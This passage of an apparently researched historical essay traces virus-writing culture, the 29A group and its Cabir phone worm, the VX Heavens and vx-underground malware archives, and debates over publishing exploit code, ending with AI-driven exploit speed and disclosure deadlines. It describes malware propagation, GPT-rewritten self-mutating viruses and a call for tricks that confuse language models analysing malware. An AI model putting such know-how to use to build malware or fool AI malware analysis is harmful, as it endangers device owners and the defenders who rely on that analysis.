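A third respondent said that most virus writers would take no notice but that things had changed a lot for people who distributed viruses. The scene had lost a server called Source of Kaos, which its host ran at his workplace. His employer put him on paid leave for a few weeks and then let him go. "People are afraid to release information", the respondent wrote. He said he had been the first to come forward with the source code of one recent worm, because hardly anyone else who had it wanted the attention.

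Gordon printed these comments anonymously, so nobody can match them to her table. But if any of the three commenters was among the eleven, she counted someone who described an effect as a "no". Perhaps they meant that the arrest hadn't changed the scene overall. They may also not have wanted to admit that the police scared them.

Bontchev, one of the anti-virus researchers, went much further. He said that many very active writers had retired, others were producing less, and many had held back from releasing their viruses. He expected the effect to wear off because young people forget quickly. He had been calling for tougher laws since 1991, so he was about as biased towards seeing an effect as the virus writers were against it.

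There was more agreement that raising the chance of being caught would work better than raising the penalty. An anti-virus researcher named Dyer compared the problem to smoking in lifts in Hong Kong, where signs threatened a fine of HK$5,000 but he often smelled smoke because there was practically no chance of being fined. He thought a fine of HK$100 would soon end the habit if the authorities caught half the smokers. One of the anonymous virus writers also thought that virus writers cared more about the risk of getting caught than about what happened afterwards.

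### Counting viruses and web pages

Besides opinions, Gordon used the WildList, a monthly list of viruses that anti-virus researchers had found on ordinary users' machines. She plotted how many new viruses joined its main section each month, marked the prominent prosecutions on the graph, and found no drop after them. She admitted that the data were noisy, that a new virus takes time to spread and get reported, and that the numbers might have risen even faster without the prosecutions.

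A bigger problem is that the graph only tests what happened after cases from a single year, 1999. The monthly count of new viruses began in January 1996, and Gordon listed four cases, those of Joseph Popp, Pile, Chen and Smith. Popp's arrest and Pile's sentence both came before the count started. Popp was also hardly an amateur, since the FBI had arrested him at the end of 1989 for sending out some 20,000 disks with a program that threatened to disable people's computers unless they paid. The Chen and Smith cases both date from 1999, when email was giving virus writers a much faster way to reach people.

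Gordon also looked at how easily people could find viruses on the web. She searched Google for "virii", a plural popular with hobbyists. On 15 March 2000 she checked the first 1,000 results and found 65 sites offering viruses. On 18 August she checked the first 360 and found 102. She reported this as a rise from 6.5% to 28% of results.

The two samples aren't comparable, because Google listed the pages with the most links first. If virus sites clustered near the top, going down to the thousandth result would have lowered the March figure by adding obscure pages. But even if all 65 of the March sites had been in the first 360 results, their share would have been 18%, well below 28%, so the top of the list did contain more virus sites in August. The web as a whole may not have, because Google's total for the word rose from 5,080 to 20,600 in those five months, and it may have been finding more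 pages that already existed. Both searches also took place between Smith's arrest and his sentence, so they couldn't have shown the effect of either.

Some site owners said they had stopped offering viruses because they feared the law. Gordon reproduced pages from two such sites. One dates from January 1999, before Melissa, so Smith's arrest can't have been that owner's reason. By August 2000 new sites had replaced them, including one in the Netherlands, where offering viruses was illegal.

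### Would a ban backfire?

Some people in the anti-virus industry wanted to go further than prosecuting people like Smith. Peter Tippett, a senior figure in the field, urged Congress to make it a crime to write a virus at all.

Gordon took this idea to DEF CON, the hacker conference in Las Vegas, in the summer of 2000. She questioned 161 people as they arrived early on the first day, so that they would still be sober. She asked whether a ban on writing self-replicating code would make them less likely to write any, more likely, or neither. A sizeable group said it would make them more likely to, mostly because they thought a ban would violate their right to free speech.

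She then asked where they drew the line on a scale of eight acts, from thinking about a virus to deliberately infecting other people's computers. Those who said they would defy a ban were about as strict as everybody else. Some thought letting a virus escape by accident was worse than giving one to a friend, because it was stupid.

Gordon concluded that a ban might create more virus writers than it deterred, but what people say in a conference foyer is weak evidence for that. Writing a working virus takes effort, and hackers generally looked down on virus writers, so many of the 161 respondents had probably never wanted to write one. Gordon did say that somebody should study whether people would do what they said.

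The DEF CON question was also about writing a virus on your own computer, whereas Smith went to prison for spreading one to other people's. One of the virus writers Gordon surveyed said he wouldn't have much sympathy for Smith if Smith had spread his code maliciously. So the survey is some evidence against Tippett's ban and the part of Bontchev's proposal that covered writing viruses, but it provides very little evidence about prosecuting people who spread them.

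Gordon expected adult virus writers to respond to fear of punishment rather than respect for the law, because she considered them morally behind for their age. Her own scores suggest otherwise. At Kohlberg's stage 4, people obey the law out of duty. The adult in her study scored 4, and he defended distributing viruses by saying it was "not illegal". He may have been the only one of the four people she studied whom a law against publishing viruses would have stopped.

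### Smith's sentence and the missing survey

Gordon couldn't repeat her survey until a judge had sentenced Smith. The Register's *Justice mysteriously delayed for 'Melissa' author* (2001) reported that he was still free on bail nearly twenty months after pleading guilty, and that prosecutors had stopped talking about him.

Court papers released in September 2003 explained the silence. Within weeks of his arrest, Smith was using a false identity to talk to virus writers around the world and track them for the FBI, according to The Register (2003). He gave the FBI the name and home address of Jan de Wit, the Dutch author of the Anna Kournikova virus. AP reported that in 2001 he also recorded online conversations with Simon Vallor, the Welsh author of the Gokar virus, and that British police then arrested Vallor.

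While Gordon was asking virus writers whether Smith's arrest had changed anything, Smith was online informing on other virus writers. Her questionnaires and graphs could not detect this. The arrest helped the police catch people, whether or not it deterred anyone.

Smith's arrest didn't deter de Wit. Nearly two years later, in February 2001, his virus began infecting hundreds of thousands of computers by posing as a picture of the tennis player Anna Kournikova. Lambers (2001), in *Prosecution of Author of “Kournikova” Virus*, reported that a Dutch court gave him 150 hours of community service, partly because it was his first offence and the damage seemed limited. According to a news report cited by Ford, de Wit was also offered a job in IT.

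On 1 May 2002 a federal judge sentenced Smith to 20 months in prison and a $5,000 fine. The guideline range was 46 to 57 months, and the judge went below it because Smith had cooperated. Two days later a state judge gave him ten years, but Kelsey (2002) reported that this term would run alongside the federal one and end at the same time.

The federal judge who sentenced Melissa's creator to 20 months said prison was necessary to deter others, according to The Irish Times' *Creator of Melissa virus jailed for 20 months*. Anti-virus researchers argued over whether the sentence was long enough, and Virus Bulletin's *Lighter sentences for virus writers?* (2003) reported that hardly anybody had thought it too harsh.

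Criminologists who believe in deterrence want punishment to be swift, but three years had passed since the arrest. Gordon thought delays like this were one reason prosecutions didn't deter virus writers. By the time a court punished someone, the people who had known him had aged out of the scene, and the newcomers had little or no connection with him.

Gordon had promised to ask virus writers her questions again after Smith was sentenced and to post the results online. Ford described the 2000 survey at some length two years after the sentencing and didn't mention a second round, so it probably never took place. In 2000 Gordon wrote that she couldn't show that prosecutions helped. By 2004 she had become more confident about the first survey, writing that the evidence reinforced the virus writers' claim that prosecutions didn't help, which is more than eleven questionnaires and one graph can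 support.

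## The virus-writing group 29A and the Cabir phone worm

By the time the FBI arrested David Smith for releasing Melissa, many virus writers already looked down on people who spread viruses. In Neely's *Notes from the virus Underground*, a 1999 Rolling Stone article, a 29-year-old virus writer known as Evul said that malicious people existed but were "not accepted around us". The more ambitious groups customarily published viruses without spreading them. When a member wrote a new one, the group printed the code in its magazine and sent a copy to anti-virus firms, and everyone was supposed to keep it off other people's machines.

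29A was among the best-known virus-writing groups. In June 2004 it made public Cabir, the first worm that could spread from one mobile phone to another. The author kept to the custom of not releasing worms to infect people's devices, but within two months other people had released Cabir.

### Being first

The name 29A is 666 in hexadecimal, the base-16 notation that programmers use. The group's members lived in several countries and specialised in viruses that nobody had managed to write before. *29A folds* (Martin, 2008) credits them with the first virus for 64-bit Windows, Rugrat, and the first for Windows CE, which ran on pocket computers. *29A virus-writing gang shuts down*, by the anti-virus veteran Graham Cluley, gives a longer list that includes Stream, the first virus to use an obscure feature of Windows file storage, and Haiku, which composed Japanese-style poetry.

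A writer could get this kind of recognition without infecting anybody, as some of the Bulgarians had found. In the summer of 2004, Virus Bulletin covered new 29A creations in three consecutive issues.

The custom did not cover what readers did with the code. Opic, who edited the magazine of a group called CodeBreakers, admitted to Neely that virus writers played a part in the damage, but called it "an indirect role", like that of gun manufacturers in murders. His best-known virus, Caligula, looked for the private key to a victim's encrypted email and uploaded it to his server. He said he never meant to use the keys, and that he wrote the virus because warning software makers privately didn't work.

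Not everyone could keep this distance. Spooky, a 17-year-old in the same group, quit in April 1999 after reading logs sent back by one of his viruses, which had infected the American health insurer Blue Cross Blue Shield. RAiD was at the other extreme. He wrote a virus that could wipe a hard drive, refused to apologise to a victim, and later asked on a public forum how far his newest virus had spread. Opic and Sarah Gordon both told Neely that RAiD was not typical.

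*The Virus Underground* (Thompson, 2004) described Mario, a sixteen-year-old from a small town in Austria who took the custom seriously and still built something alarming. He called himself Second Part to Hell and had written more than 150 pieces of malware (harmful software of any kind). He preferred not to destroy data, partly because it was too easy and partly because it was mean.

But to see whether he could, Mario had also written a program that generated Trojans, which are harmful programs that pose as something useful. Anybody could download it from his website. Thompson, who had never written a virus, used it to make a Trojan that would erase a hard drive, and it took him less than a minute. The program displayed a warning that spreading the result was illegal. Mario dragged the file to the bin and said, "I don't think we should touch that."

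Mario was careful with his own copy, but he had no control over copies strangers might make. The notice may have put off a few people who hadn't thought about it, and it probably let him feel that the responsibility had passed to someone else.

### Cabir, June to December 2004

On 14 June 2004 a 29A member known as VirusBuster sent a file named Caribe.sis to all the major anti-virus firms, according to Trend Micro (2012), one of those firms. Another member, a Spaniard who used the name Vallez, had written it. At the Russian firm Kaspersky, an analyst finishing his shift noticed an email with no text and an attachment he couldn't identify. Kaspersky's *The very first mobile malware* (2014) says his night-shift colleague worked out that it ran on Symbian, the operating system in Nokia's smartphones.

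The worm, which the industry named Cabir, spread by Bluetooth, the short-range radio that lets phones swap files within about ten metres. An infected phone searched for other phones nearby and offered them a copy. The other phone's owner had to accept the file, but if they refused, the request reappeared immediately, and they couldn't use the phone until they accepted or walked out of range. Cabir did no deliberate damage, though the constant searching drained the battery.

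Anti-virus firms struggled to study Cabir without infecting nearby phones. The Finnish company F-Secure took four infected phones to the bomb shelter under its offices and posted a guard at the door, its head of research recalled (Hypponen (2006), in *Malware Goes Mobile*). Kaspersky's analysts learned about the problem when people from neighbouring offices complained that something was infecting their phones.

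Vallez thought the time was right for a phone virus because Symbian was popular and had good programming tools and security weaknesses. He considered letting the worm also send itself by picture message, which would have spread it from country to country, but decided against it because the messages would have cost the victims money.

He posted Cabir on a website but didn't spread it himself. Other people released it in South-East Asia within two months. They didn't need to understand the code, because a working copy of a worm spreads by itself.

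At the end of December somebody put the source code online. Naraine (2004), in *Source Code for Cabir Cell Phone Worm Released*, quoted a Kaspersky analyst who believed that 29A had planned to print the code in the next issue of its magazine and that someone with access had released it first. According to a later Trend Micro account, 29A released the code itself. In both accounts the group intended to publish, so a leak would mostly have affected the date.

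F-Secure had found at least seven variants of Cabir that month and thought people had built them from the original source code. The original infected only one other phone each time its host restarted. The variants had no such limit, so they spread more easily. F-Secure considered the limit a flaw, though a cautious author might have put it there on purpose. By then Cabir had turned up among ordinary users in seven countries, so publishing the source code can't explain how it first got out.

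### The worm that got its own name

A Brazilian programmer, Marcos Velasco, made some simple changes to Cabir and sent the results to anti-virus companies, which kept classifying them as Cabir because there was no major difference. Trend Micro says he was unhappy about this, so he changed the worm so that it could also insert itself into the installation files of other phone programs. The companies accepted that version as a new worm and called it Lasco, apparently after part of his surname.

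Velasco had followed custom by sending his work to the right people. But under the companies' naming practice, his work got a new name only if he made a more dangerous change. The companies couldn't easily have avoided this, because customers need different names for programs that behave differently, but they could have chosen a name that didn't sound like his.

Other people built Cabir into their own programs. One program copied the victim's whole address book to the first phone within Bluetooth range. Others used Cabir to carry Skulls, a Trojan that disabled the phone's programs and replaced their icons with skulls. In 2005 a harmful version of Cabir spread so fast through the crowd at the athletics world championships in Helsinki that the stadium's operators showed warnings on the big screen.

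In March 2005 a hacker called e10dor released CommWarrior, a worm that could send itself by picture message. Vallez had left that feature out of his own worm nine months earlier because of a scruple that e10dor did not share. CommWarrior spread by Bluetooth during the day, when its victims were likely to be near other phones, and messaged their contacts at night. It reached at least 20 countries.

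### How much of the growth came from Cabir

Hypponen wrote that the number of phone viruses grew from one to more than 200 in two years. Some were direct descendants of Cabir, and according to Kaspersky's account, the magazine article encouraged other virus writers to develop the idea. There are good reasons not to blame 29A for the whole increase.

Hypponen pointed out that the number of PC viruses had grown at roughly the same rate in the two years after Brain, the first PC virus, appeared in 1986. This suggests that a popular new kind of computer attracts virus writers at about that speed regardless of who writes the first virus. Symbian ran about 70% of smartphones at the time, and nearly all the phone worms and Trojans were written for it. Skulls, the largest family of phone malware for a year or two, overwrote system files, a method it did not take from Cabir.

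Trend Micro dates the first phone Trojan written for profit to August 2004, the same summer as Cabir. It was a pirated copy of the game Mosquitos that secretly sent text messages to a premium-rate number. RedBrowser, which appeared in early 2006, promised Russian users cheap web access and sent messages costing about five dollars each. Neither Trojan needed to spread itself like a worm, because people installed it as a free program they wanted, and the messages were charged to their phone bills.

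By 2009 the overwhelming majority of new phone malware was designed to make money. Kaspersky counted a few hundred viruses for Symbian after Cabir, and by 2014 its collection held more than 340,000 samples of mobile malware, over 99% of them for Google's Android system, where Cabir couldn't run. One virus can have many samples, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is far too big for that to matter. Cabir probably made Bluetooth worms appear sooner and gave less skilled people something to modify. 29A seems unlikely to have made much difference to the later boom in phone crime.

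### Why 29A closed

In November 2004 a Russian court fined a 29A member, Eugene Suchkov, after he admitted writing two viruses. The same month, police questioned a Czech member, Marek Strihavka, who wrote as Benny, and took his computers. In early 2008 VirusBuster, who seems to have been the last active member, announced on the group's website that 29A was over and thanked "all the people that worked hard" on it.

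Cluley suggested that the members had finally noticed how many cybercriminals were going to prison. He also said the group had written nothing for some time, and that organised gangs were producing a growing share of new malware. Any of these could be the reason, as could the ageing out that Gordon found among the virus writers she studied.

Prosecution doesn't explain the end of 29A especially well. *Second Part to Hell's artworks*, a log of the scene that Second Part To Hell (2019) kept for many years, lists an issue of the group's magazine for 2005, after the fine and the search. That issue was apparently the last. Police attention may have persuaded a few members to leave, but it didn't stop the group at once.

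Competition from criminals is a weak explanation for 29A's decline. A gang that steals bank passwords isn't competing with a hobbyist who wants to write the first virus for an obscure system. Other hobbyists also kept publishing. The group rRlf lasted until 2007, the group EOF ran from 2007 to 2011, and the magazine valhalla started in 2011. Commercial malware may have hurt 29A indirectly, by making the police and the public less patient with anyone who wrote viruses.

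That leaves out ageing. The group had been publishing since 1996, so a member who joined at twenty in its first years would have been around thirty at the end. Thompson said in *The Virus Industry*, a 2004 WNYC Studios radio interview, that none of the active writers he had met was over thirty. The most likely main cause of the group's end is that members drifted away and too few newcomers replaced them, though nobody seems to have asked the members.

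Some virus writers never left the hobby. Second Part to Hell was still contributing to a virus-writing magazine in November 2023, when he was probably about 35. He once listed five groups and magazines whose overlapping runs covered 1994 to 2012, and noted with some awe that a writer called roy g biv had contributed to all of them. In 2012 he invited people to join him if they see virus writing as an artistic challenge and "loathe criminals who spread malware for earning money". For people like him, the custom against spreading viruses helped make the hobby respectable enough to keep.

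Breaking the custom could lead to a job. Ashley Towns, a 21-year-old Australian student, wrote a worm and released it onto strangers' iPhones. It infected phones whose owners had removed Apple's restrictions and changed the background to a picture of the singer Rick Astley. Trend Micro reported that an Australian company that made phone apps then hired him.

### The seizure of VX Heavens

For years, hobbyists kept this material on VX Heavens, a website run by a Ukrainian who used the name herm1t. It held virus code, tutorials and articles, and its motto was "Viruses don't harm, ignorance does!" Anti-virus analysts and academics used it too.

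Whether such a library breaks the law depends on what counts as spreading. In December 2011 Second Part to Hell attended the trial of an Austrian who had written a bootkit, a program that takes control of a PC before Windows starts, and had shown it at hacker conferences. The court acquitted him. According to Second Part to Hell, the law covered only software made predominantly for malicious purposes, and the prosecutor immediately challenged the verdict.

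Ukrainian police took a harder line and seized the VX Heavens server on 23 March 2012. According to the site's notice, reproduced in Cluley's *VX Heavens, old-school virus-writing website, raided by police*, they had acted on a tip-off about malware "placed" where anyone could get it. The notice cited an article of the criminal code about creating malicious programs with intent to sell or spread them. The police apparently considered offering malware to anyone close enough to spreading it, while herm1t's supporters saw the seizure as an attack on a library. Cluley thought the users were old-school hobbyists and probably not comparable to organised criminals, but he had little sympathy for anyone surprised by the raid.

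Eric Filiol, a French researcher who headed the anti-virus association EICAR, wrote a letter in support of herm1t, and sympathisers set up a campaign called Saving Private Herm1t. According to iTnews' *VXer site rises after raid*, users made a 44-gigabyte copy of the site and shared it by BitTorrent, which passes files directly between users' computers. An unknown number of people therefore had the site's contents, even though the police had the server.

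The site came back on 6 July 2013. Virus writers seem to have been as busy as before during the fifteen months it was offline. In January 2013 Second Part to Hell started a list of the programming languages that already had a virus and invited people to add new ones. By June they had added 33. The list is decent evidence that losing their main library didn't discourage people who already wrote viruses, although he was an enthusiast counting his friends' achievements and most of these viruses were curiosities. The loss may have discouraged beginners, who needed the tutorials more and wouldn't appear on his list.

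### vx-underground and AI-written malware

The pseudonymous smelly_vx read VX Heavens as a teenager. Years later he looked for the site, couldn't find it and decided to build a replacement, vx-underground, which he launched in May 2019. Within months many web hosts had banned it, including some that he said were happy to host neo-Nazis. At the time of his interview with Smilyanets, *How vx-underground is building a hacker's dream library*, the site held about 35 million malware samples and had received $13,000 in donations during 2021. Everyone involved had a regular job.

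vx-underground has kept the dark artwork of 29A, but most of what it publishes is other people's work, and many of those people are criminals. Its public code collection, *MalwareSourceCode*, has a disclaimer of liability on the front page. In 2025 the group added the leaked source code of ERMAC, a Trojan that steals banking details from Android phones. In May 2026 it announced about 200,000 more samples and admitted it had stopped counting.

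The group says it shares every malware sample it gets and doesn't publish leaked files that aren't malware. Its other stated rule, in smelly_vx's words, is "we do not commit crime". He said he had hesitated to share source code for ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, because he didn't want to help amateur criminal groups. But he reckoned that nine times out of ten the code ended up on Telegram or a forum anyway, and that holding it back would only hinder legitimate researchers.

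He may be right about most leaks. The argument is weaker for the tenth case, and even for the other nine, a well-indexed library is easier for a beginner to use than a dozen forums. Bontchev made much the same complaint about published source code in 1991. But smelly_vx said that people from anti-virus companies and universities belonged to the group's inner circle, and they presumably find the collection useful.

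vx-underground has been scornful of malware written with AI. In a 2026 post, it mocked a program that Russian scammers had aimed at players of the game Counter-Strike, saying it was "100% written using Claude or ChatGPT". The code still contained notes in Russian explaining what each part did and where its files were. One clumsy program is weak evidence about other AI-written malware.

A broader count supports this. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate*, reported that Unit 42, a research team at the security firm Palo Alto Networks, had gathered 405 malware samples with some link to AI and found that only 12 had reached machines in real use. The team, whose employer sells malware defences, concluded that AI changes how people write the code but not how it runs, so existing defences still catch it.

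Twelve out of 405 also offers limited reassurance. According to Neely, 132 of some 40,000 known viruses were spreading among ordinary users in July 1999. That was a much smaller share, yet Melissa had still overloaded email servers across North America that spring. The count also depends on recognising the AI's work, which is harder when a criminal deletes the explanatory notes.

Hobbyists have been experimenting with AI. In 2023 Second Part to Hell published viruses that used OpenAI's GPT models to rewrite their own code, an updated version of what Dark Avenger's Mutation Engine did in 1992. None of the scanners he checked could detect them. In January 2024 he published a demonstration program that could detect them, much as T.P. in Sofia had once written a virus and then a program to block it.

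The magazine that printed his viruses, tmp.0ut, still asks for new ways to infect computers running Unix-like systems such as Linux. The *Call For Papers* for its fifth volume, due 1 May 2026, accepts only text files and no ready-to-run programs. The editors want tricks that confuse language models when they analyse malware, but they don't want "AI generated filler".

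## Exploit writers and the dispute over publishing attack code

Virus writers had trouble defending publication, but exploit writers had a good argument for it, because many software companies did not fix a flaw until the public knew about it. During the 1990s, many hobbyists who hunted for flaws came to see publishing them as a duty, though they disagreed about how long to wait first and whether to include working attack code.

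### Bugtraq

In 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a mailing list where anyone could post a security flaw and discuss how to fix it, according to Synack's *From subversives to CEOs*. Before then, experts had shared such details mostly on closed lists, and companies could take as long as they liked to fix the flaws.

Some of the best evidence of how slow companies could be to fix flaws comes from Google. Its researchers spent more than a decade reporting flaws privately and letting the software's maker decide when to publish them. Project Zero (2019), the Google team that looks for flaws in its own and other companies' software, wrote that many fixes took over six months and some never came. Amateurs presumably had even less success getting flaws fixed.

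In *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?*, Rauch (1999) made the case for full disclosure. He had helped found SecurityFocus, which by then ran Bugtraq. He argued that the honest person who reports a flaw often isn't the first to find it, and that exploits for privately reported flaws kept appearing before the makers had finished a patch (a repair that users install). Administrators who know about an unpatched flaw can at least switch the program off or watch it closely.

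Rauch also thought that programmers learned from the list. His example was the buffer overrun, which happens when a program copies more data into a part of memory than it has made room for. He wrote that new exploits of this kind had slowed from about ten a week to a trickle because so many programmers now understood the mistake. He was too optimistic. Code Red in 2001 and Slammer in 2003, two of the worst worms of the next few years, both used buffer overruns.

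Critics blamed Code Red on eEye, a security firm that had published a detailed description of the flaw the worm exploited. Levy (2001), in *Full Disclosure is a necessary evil*, replied that the worm used a different and more sophisticated method than the one eEye had described. Its author had also adapted an earlier worm, which attacked a flaw whose details nobody had published. So secrecy hadn't stopped the earlier worm, although Levy accepted that the announcement of the flaw Code Red used had triggered its release.

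### What the rules asked of a hobbyist

If Marta, the bookkeeper with the faulty recipe program, had wanted to do the right thing about the flaw, the advice she got would have depended on whom she asked.

Levy, who moderated Bugtraq under the name Aleph One, recommended in *Administrivia* (Aleph One, 1999) that anyone who found a flaw tell the company that made the software and give it a week or two to reply. If the company replied, the finder should allow whatever time they thought the repair needed, and post the flaw if the company kept missing its deadlines. Finders could skip these steps if they believed attackers were already using the flaw. Levy added that he would rather people posted a flaw without telling the company than kept it to themselves.

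The hacker rain forest puppy turned this sort of advice into a formal policy in 2000, and the second version incorporated more than 400 suggestions from other people. *Full Disclosure Policy (RFPolicy) v2.0* (rain forest puppy, 2000) gave the company five working days to answer Marta's email and then required it to send her news at least every five working days. She could publish if the company went silent, but if it kept talking, she was expected to be patient and help it reproduce the problem. Rain forest puppy told companies that wanted longer than five days that they weren't strictly entitled to any time at all. He wanted companies to credit finders publicly, and strongly discouraged payment in case it looked like extortion.

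Despite its title, his policy is an early form of coordinated disclosure. The main argument for telling the company first is that ordinary users can't repair software themselves, so publishing before a patch exists exposes them to attackers. The weakness of this approach is that a company can keep a cooperative hobbyist waiting for months.

With a fixed deadline, Marta would no longer have to judge whether the company was really trying, because she would name a date and keep to it. In October 2000 CERT/CC, a coordination centre that collects reports of flaws, began publishing flaws 45 days after the first report whether or not a patch existed, barring special circumstances (CERT/CC, 2000). Project Zero later chose 90 days.

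By July 2025 Project Zero had set this deadline for 2,131 flaws, and companies had fixed 95.5% of them in time. One company responded 40% faster than it had seven years earlier. Some of this speed may have come from delaying fixes for flaws other people reported, since the team understood that some companies put its reports ahead of those without a deadline. Companies would also take a deadline from Marta less seriously than one from Google.

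The anti-sec faction, short for "anti-security", opposed public disclosure. An anonymous policy on the website of Anti Security, archived in 2001, told hackers not to announce flaws or post exploits in public. They could keep an exploit to themselves or share it with a few people they trusted completely, but they must never pass on one that somebody else had written. The policy said that anyone who sincerely cared about security should report flaws only to the company. If a private exploit leaked, its author had to warn the company.

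The anti-sec argument was that the people waiting for new posts on Bugtraq were mostly "script kiddies" (people who run other people's attack code without understanding it) rather than administrators, and that each new exploit let thousands of these script kiddies attack unpatched machines. The anonymous author also accused people who posted exploits of wanting fame and jobs. In his view, a real hacker found a flaw for the thrill of it and then looked for another.

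The anti-sec hackers had a purer amateur ethic than Bugtraq's, and their worry about script kiddies was reasonable. Marcus Ranum, who had founded a company selling intrusion-detection software, told the Black Hat security conference in July 2000 that full disclosure was "creating armies and armies of script kiddies", according to ZDNet's *CERT to disclose software flaws*. But he also wanted people to stop writing attack tools, while the anti-sec hackers meant to keep writing them for their friends.

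Private exploits also leak, as the anonymous author admitted. Levy listed several that had escaped from small groups, and he thought larger groups would do worse. Marta could follow the anti-sec policy with very little work. But unless she chose to tell the company, everyone with the recipe program would stay exposed to anyone less scrupulous who found the same flaw.

In July 2009 a group using the name Anti-Sec broke into ImageShack, a large image-hosting site, and replaced many of its pictures with a manifesto. Dark Reading's *'Anti-Sec' Group Hacks Popular Image Site, Demands Changes In Security Research* (2009) quoted the group's complaint that security firms used full disclosure to scare people into buying their products. In a message to another mailing list, Anti-Sec also threatened to wipe Milw0rm, a website that published exploits. The group may have had no members in common with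 the 2001 site, but it was attacking strangers, as the 2001 policy had accused script kiddies of doing.

### Litchfield and the Slammer worm

David Litchfield, a co-founder of the British security firm NGSSoftware, was a professional, but he described his research as a "fun, intellectual pursuit". In May 2002 a bank in Frankfurt hired his firm to attack its database servers, which ran Microsoft's SQL Server. In *The Inside Story of SQL Slammer* (2010), Litchfield recalled finding a buffer overrun that was trivial to exploit, writing an exploit and sending it to Microsoft.

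He then did nearly everything advocates of coordinated disclosure asked for. He got Microsoft's permission to speak about the flaw and waited for the patch. In August 2002 he demonstrated his code at Black Hat, warned that the next big worm could exploit the flaw, and published the code.

The Slammer worm appeared on 25 January 2003. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that it infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines on the internet within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 in all. It had no destructive code, but its copies flooded networks. Airlines cancelled flights, and some Bank of America cash machines failed, as did the data-entry terminals at the emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington. Administrators began blocking the traffic within an hour, but the worm had already infected nearly every machine it could.

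Litchfield changed his mind more than once in the following days. He told The Washington Post that he would "probably no longer publish such code". Smith (2003) passed the remark on to Bugtraq in *David Litchfield talks about the SQL Worm in the Washington Post* and asked for a fuller explanation. Litchfield (2003) replied on the list the same day. He wrote that the worm's author had plainly used his code as a template, since the worm shared several of the same memory addresses, and he thought this had saved the author about twenty minutes. But he didn't want to have contributed if the next worm killed someone by knocking out emergency services, and he was undecided about publishing such code again.

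Other members of the list pushed Litchfield to continue. Coombs (2003), in *Response to David Litchfield on Responsible Disclosure and Infosec Research*, called the worm "a gem" because it had identified exactly the computers that most needed attention. A week later Leyden (2003), in *Slammer*, reported that Litchfield would go on publishing. None of the people who wrote to him had asked him to stop, and seven said they had used published exploits to get a bigger security budget. This isn't surprising, since most of the people who wrote to him read Bugtraq.

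He argued mainly that withholding exploit code protects hardly anyone once a patch is out. A skilled person can compare the patched program with the old one, find the difference within minutes and write an exploit soon afterwards. He reckoned thousands of people could do this. Publishing the details gave everybody else the same knowledge, including firms that make detection tools.

The claim about twenty minutes is plausible, but nobody can check it because the police never caught Slammer's author. Moore and colleagues found two mistakes in the part of the worm that picked its targets. That part didn't come from Litchfield, though, and someone can be careless with random numbers and still know how to exploit a buffer overrun.

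Litchfield's own estimates are also evidence against the idea that publishing code gets people to patch. He guessed from his firm's work for clients that nine in ten SQL Servers were unpatched before the Slammer worm and only one in ten immediately after it. If that is roughly right, only about a tenth of administrators had patched after six months with a patch available, a conference demonstration and a public exploit, and most of the others did so only after the worm.

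### Measuring what publication does

Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 1*, a study with the security company Kenna, covered 94,597 published flaws. About 23% had exploit code, but only 2% showed signs of real attacks. Attacks were seven times as likely where exploit code existed, and the number detected rose fivefold after its release.

Some of that sevenfold difference must come from popularity, because exploit writers and criminals both prefer flaws in widely used software. Popularity explains the fivefold jump less well, because that figure compares flaws before and after release. But Kenna Security (2020) conceded that published code might also improve detection by helping anti-virus firms recognise attacks already under way. Wade Baker, one of the researchers, still suspected a link between publication and attacks, saying "where there's smoke, there's fire".

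A later volume, Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7*, used data from nearly 500 organisations on flaws published between 2017 and 2020 to study exploits that came out before the patch. Attacks on these flaws started 98 days earlier on average. Organisations also took about ten days longer to fix them, the opposite of what supporters of full disclosure would predict.

I don't think the 98 days are simply a result of publishing early. Researchers sometimes publish before a patch because attackers have already found the flaw, as Aleph One advised, and in those cases the attacks led to the publication. The ten days weaken the case for early release more, because they bear directly on the claim that it makes people patch sooner.

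Published attack code also includes general tools, such as programs that steal passwords or control a hacked computer remotely. Paul Litvak of the security firm Intezer collected 129 such tools and searched malware samples and security reports to find out who uses them. According to Information Security Buzz (2020), the users he looked at ranged from low-level malware gangs to hackers working for governments.

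Litvak's map shows that attackers use free tools, but not which attacks would have failed without them. A government agency could write its own tools, so a free one mostly saves it money. *Advanced Pasta Threat* (Litvak, 2020) lists this saving among the critics' main complaints, because making attackers pay for development is one of the few ways to slow them down. A small gang may be getting a tool it could never have built.

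Supporters of these tools reply that companies need them to test their own systems. PortSwigger's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* (2020) also reported the argument that the tools help defenders prepare for new techniques and teach newcomers the trade. Project Zero argued that its own exploit code usually covers only one step of an attack and needs a lot more work before a criminal can use it. That is a fair argument for publishing Project Zero's code, but it doesn't apply to a polished tool that comes with instructions.

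### AI and the shrinking deadline

In 2003 Litchfield needed a skilled person to turn a patch into an exploit within minutes. AI models have since made that skill much less important. In 2026 The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reported the security researcher Himanshu Anand's argument that the 90-day disclosure window no longer made sense.

Google came to a similar view in November 2026. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, wrote that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in programs where it once found a few a year. She thought it reasonable to assume that attackers have an exploit as soon as a patch comes out. The team had previously withheld the details of a flaw for 30 days after its patch, so that users had time to install it. She called this delay pointless now, and harmful because it gave users a false sense of secrecy.

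Project Zero will now publish a flaw 90 days after reporting it to the company, whether or not the company has fixed it. The limit falls to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. The team is shortening it gradually because companies warned that a sudden change would leave users exposed and that some might stop trying to meet the deadline.

Three days later the AI company Anthropic cut its limit from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting in January 2027. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gave as one reason that different people now find the same flaw more often. Rauch made much the same argument in 1999, and AI has strengthened it considerably. AI has also weakened the anti-sec policy, because a hacker can no longer expect an undisclosed flaw to stay secret for years.

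The two companies disagree about what should happen after a patch. Anthropic will still wait 30 days before sharing full technical details. If Silvanovich is right about attackers, that wait mostly keeps the details from defenders. But some attackers must still be slow or unskilled, and the wait protects people who are late to update from them. Neither company published figures that would settle the disagreement.

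Shorter deadlines are also hard on the amateurs who maintain free software in their spare time. Anthropic promised to send a suggested fix where it could, and to agree on a manageable pace before sending many reports to one project.

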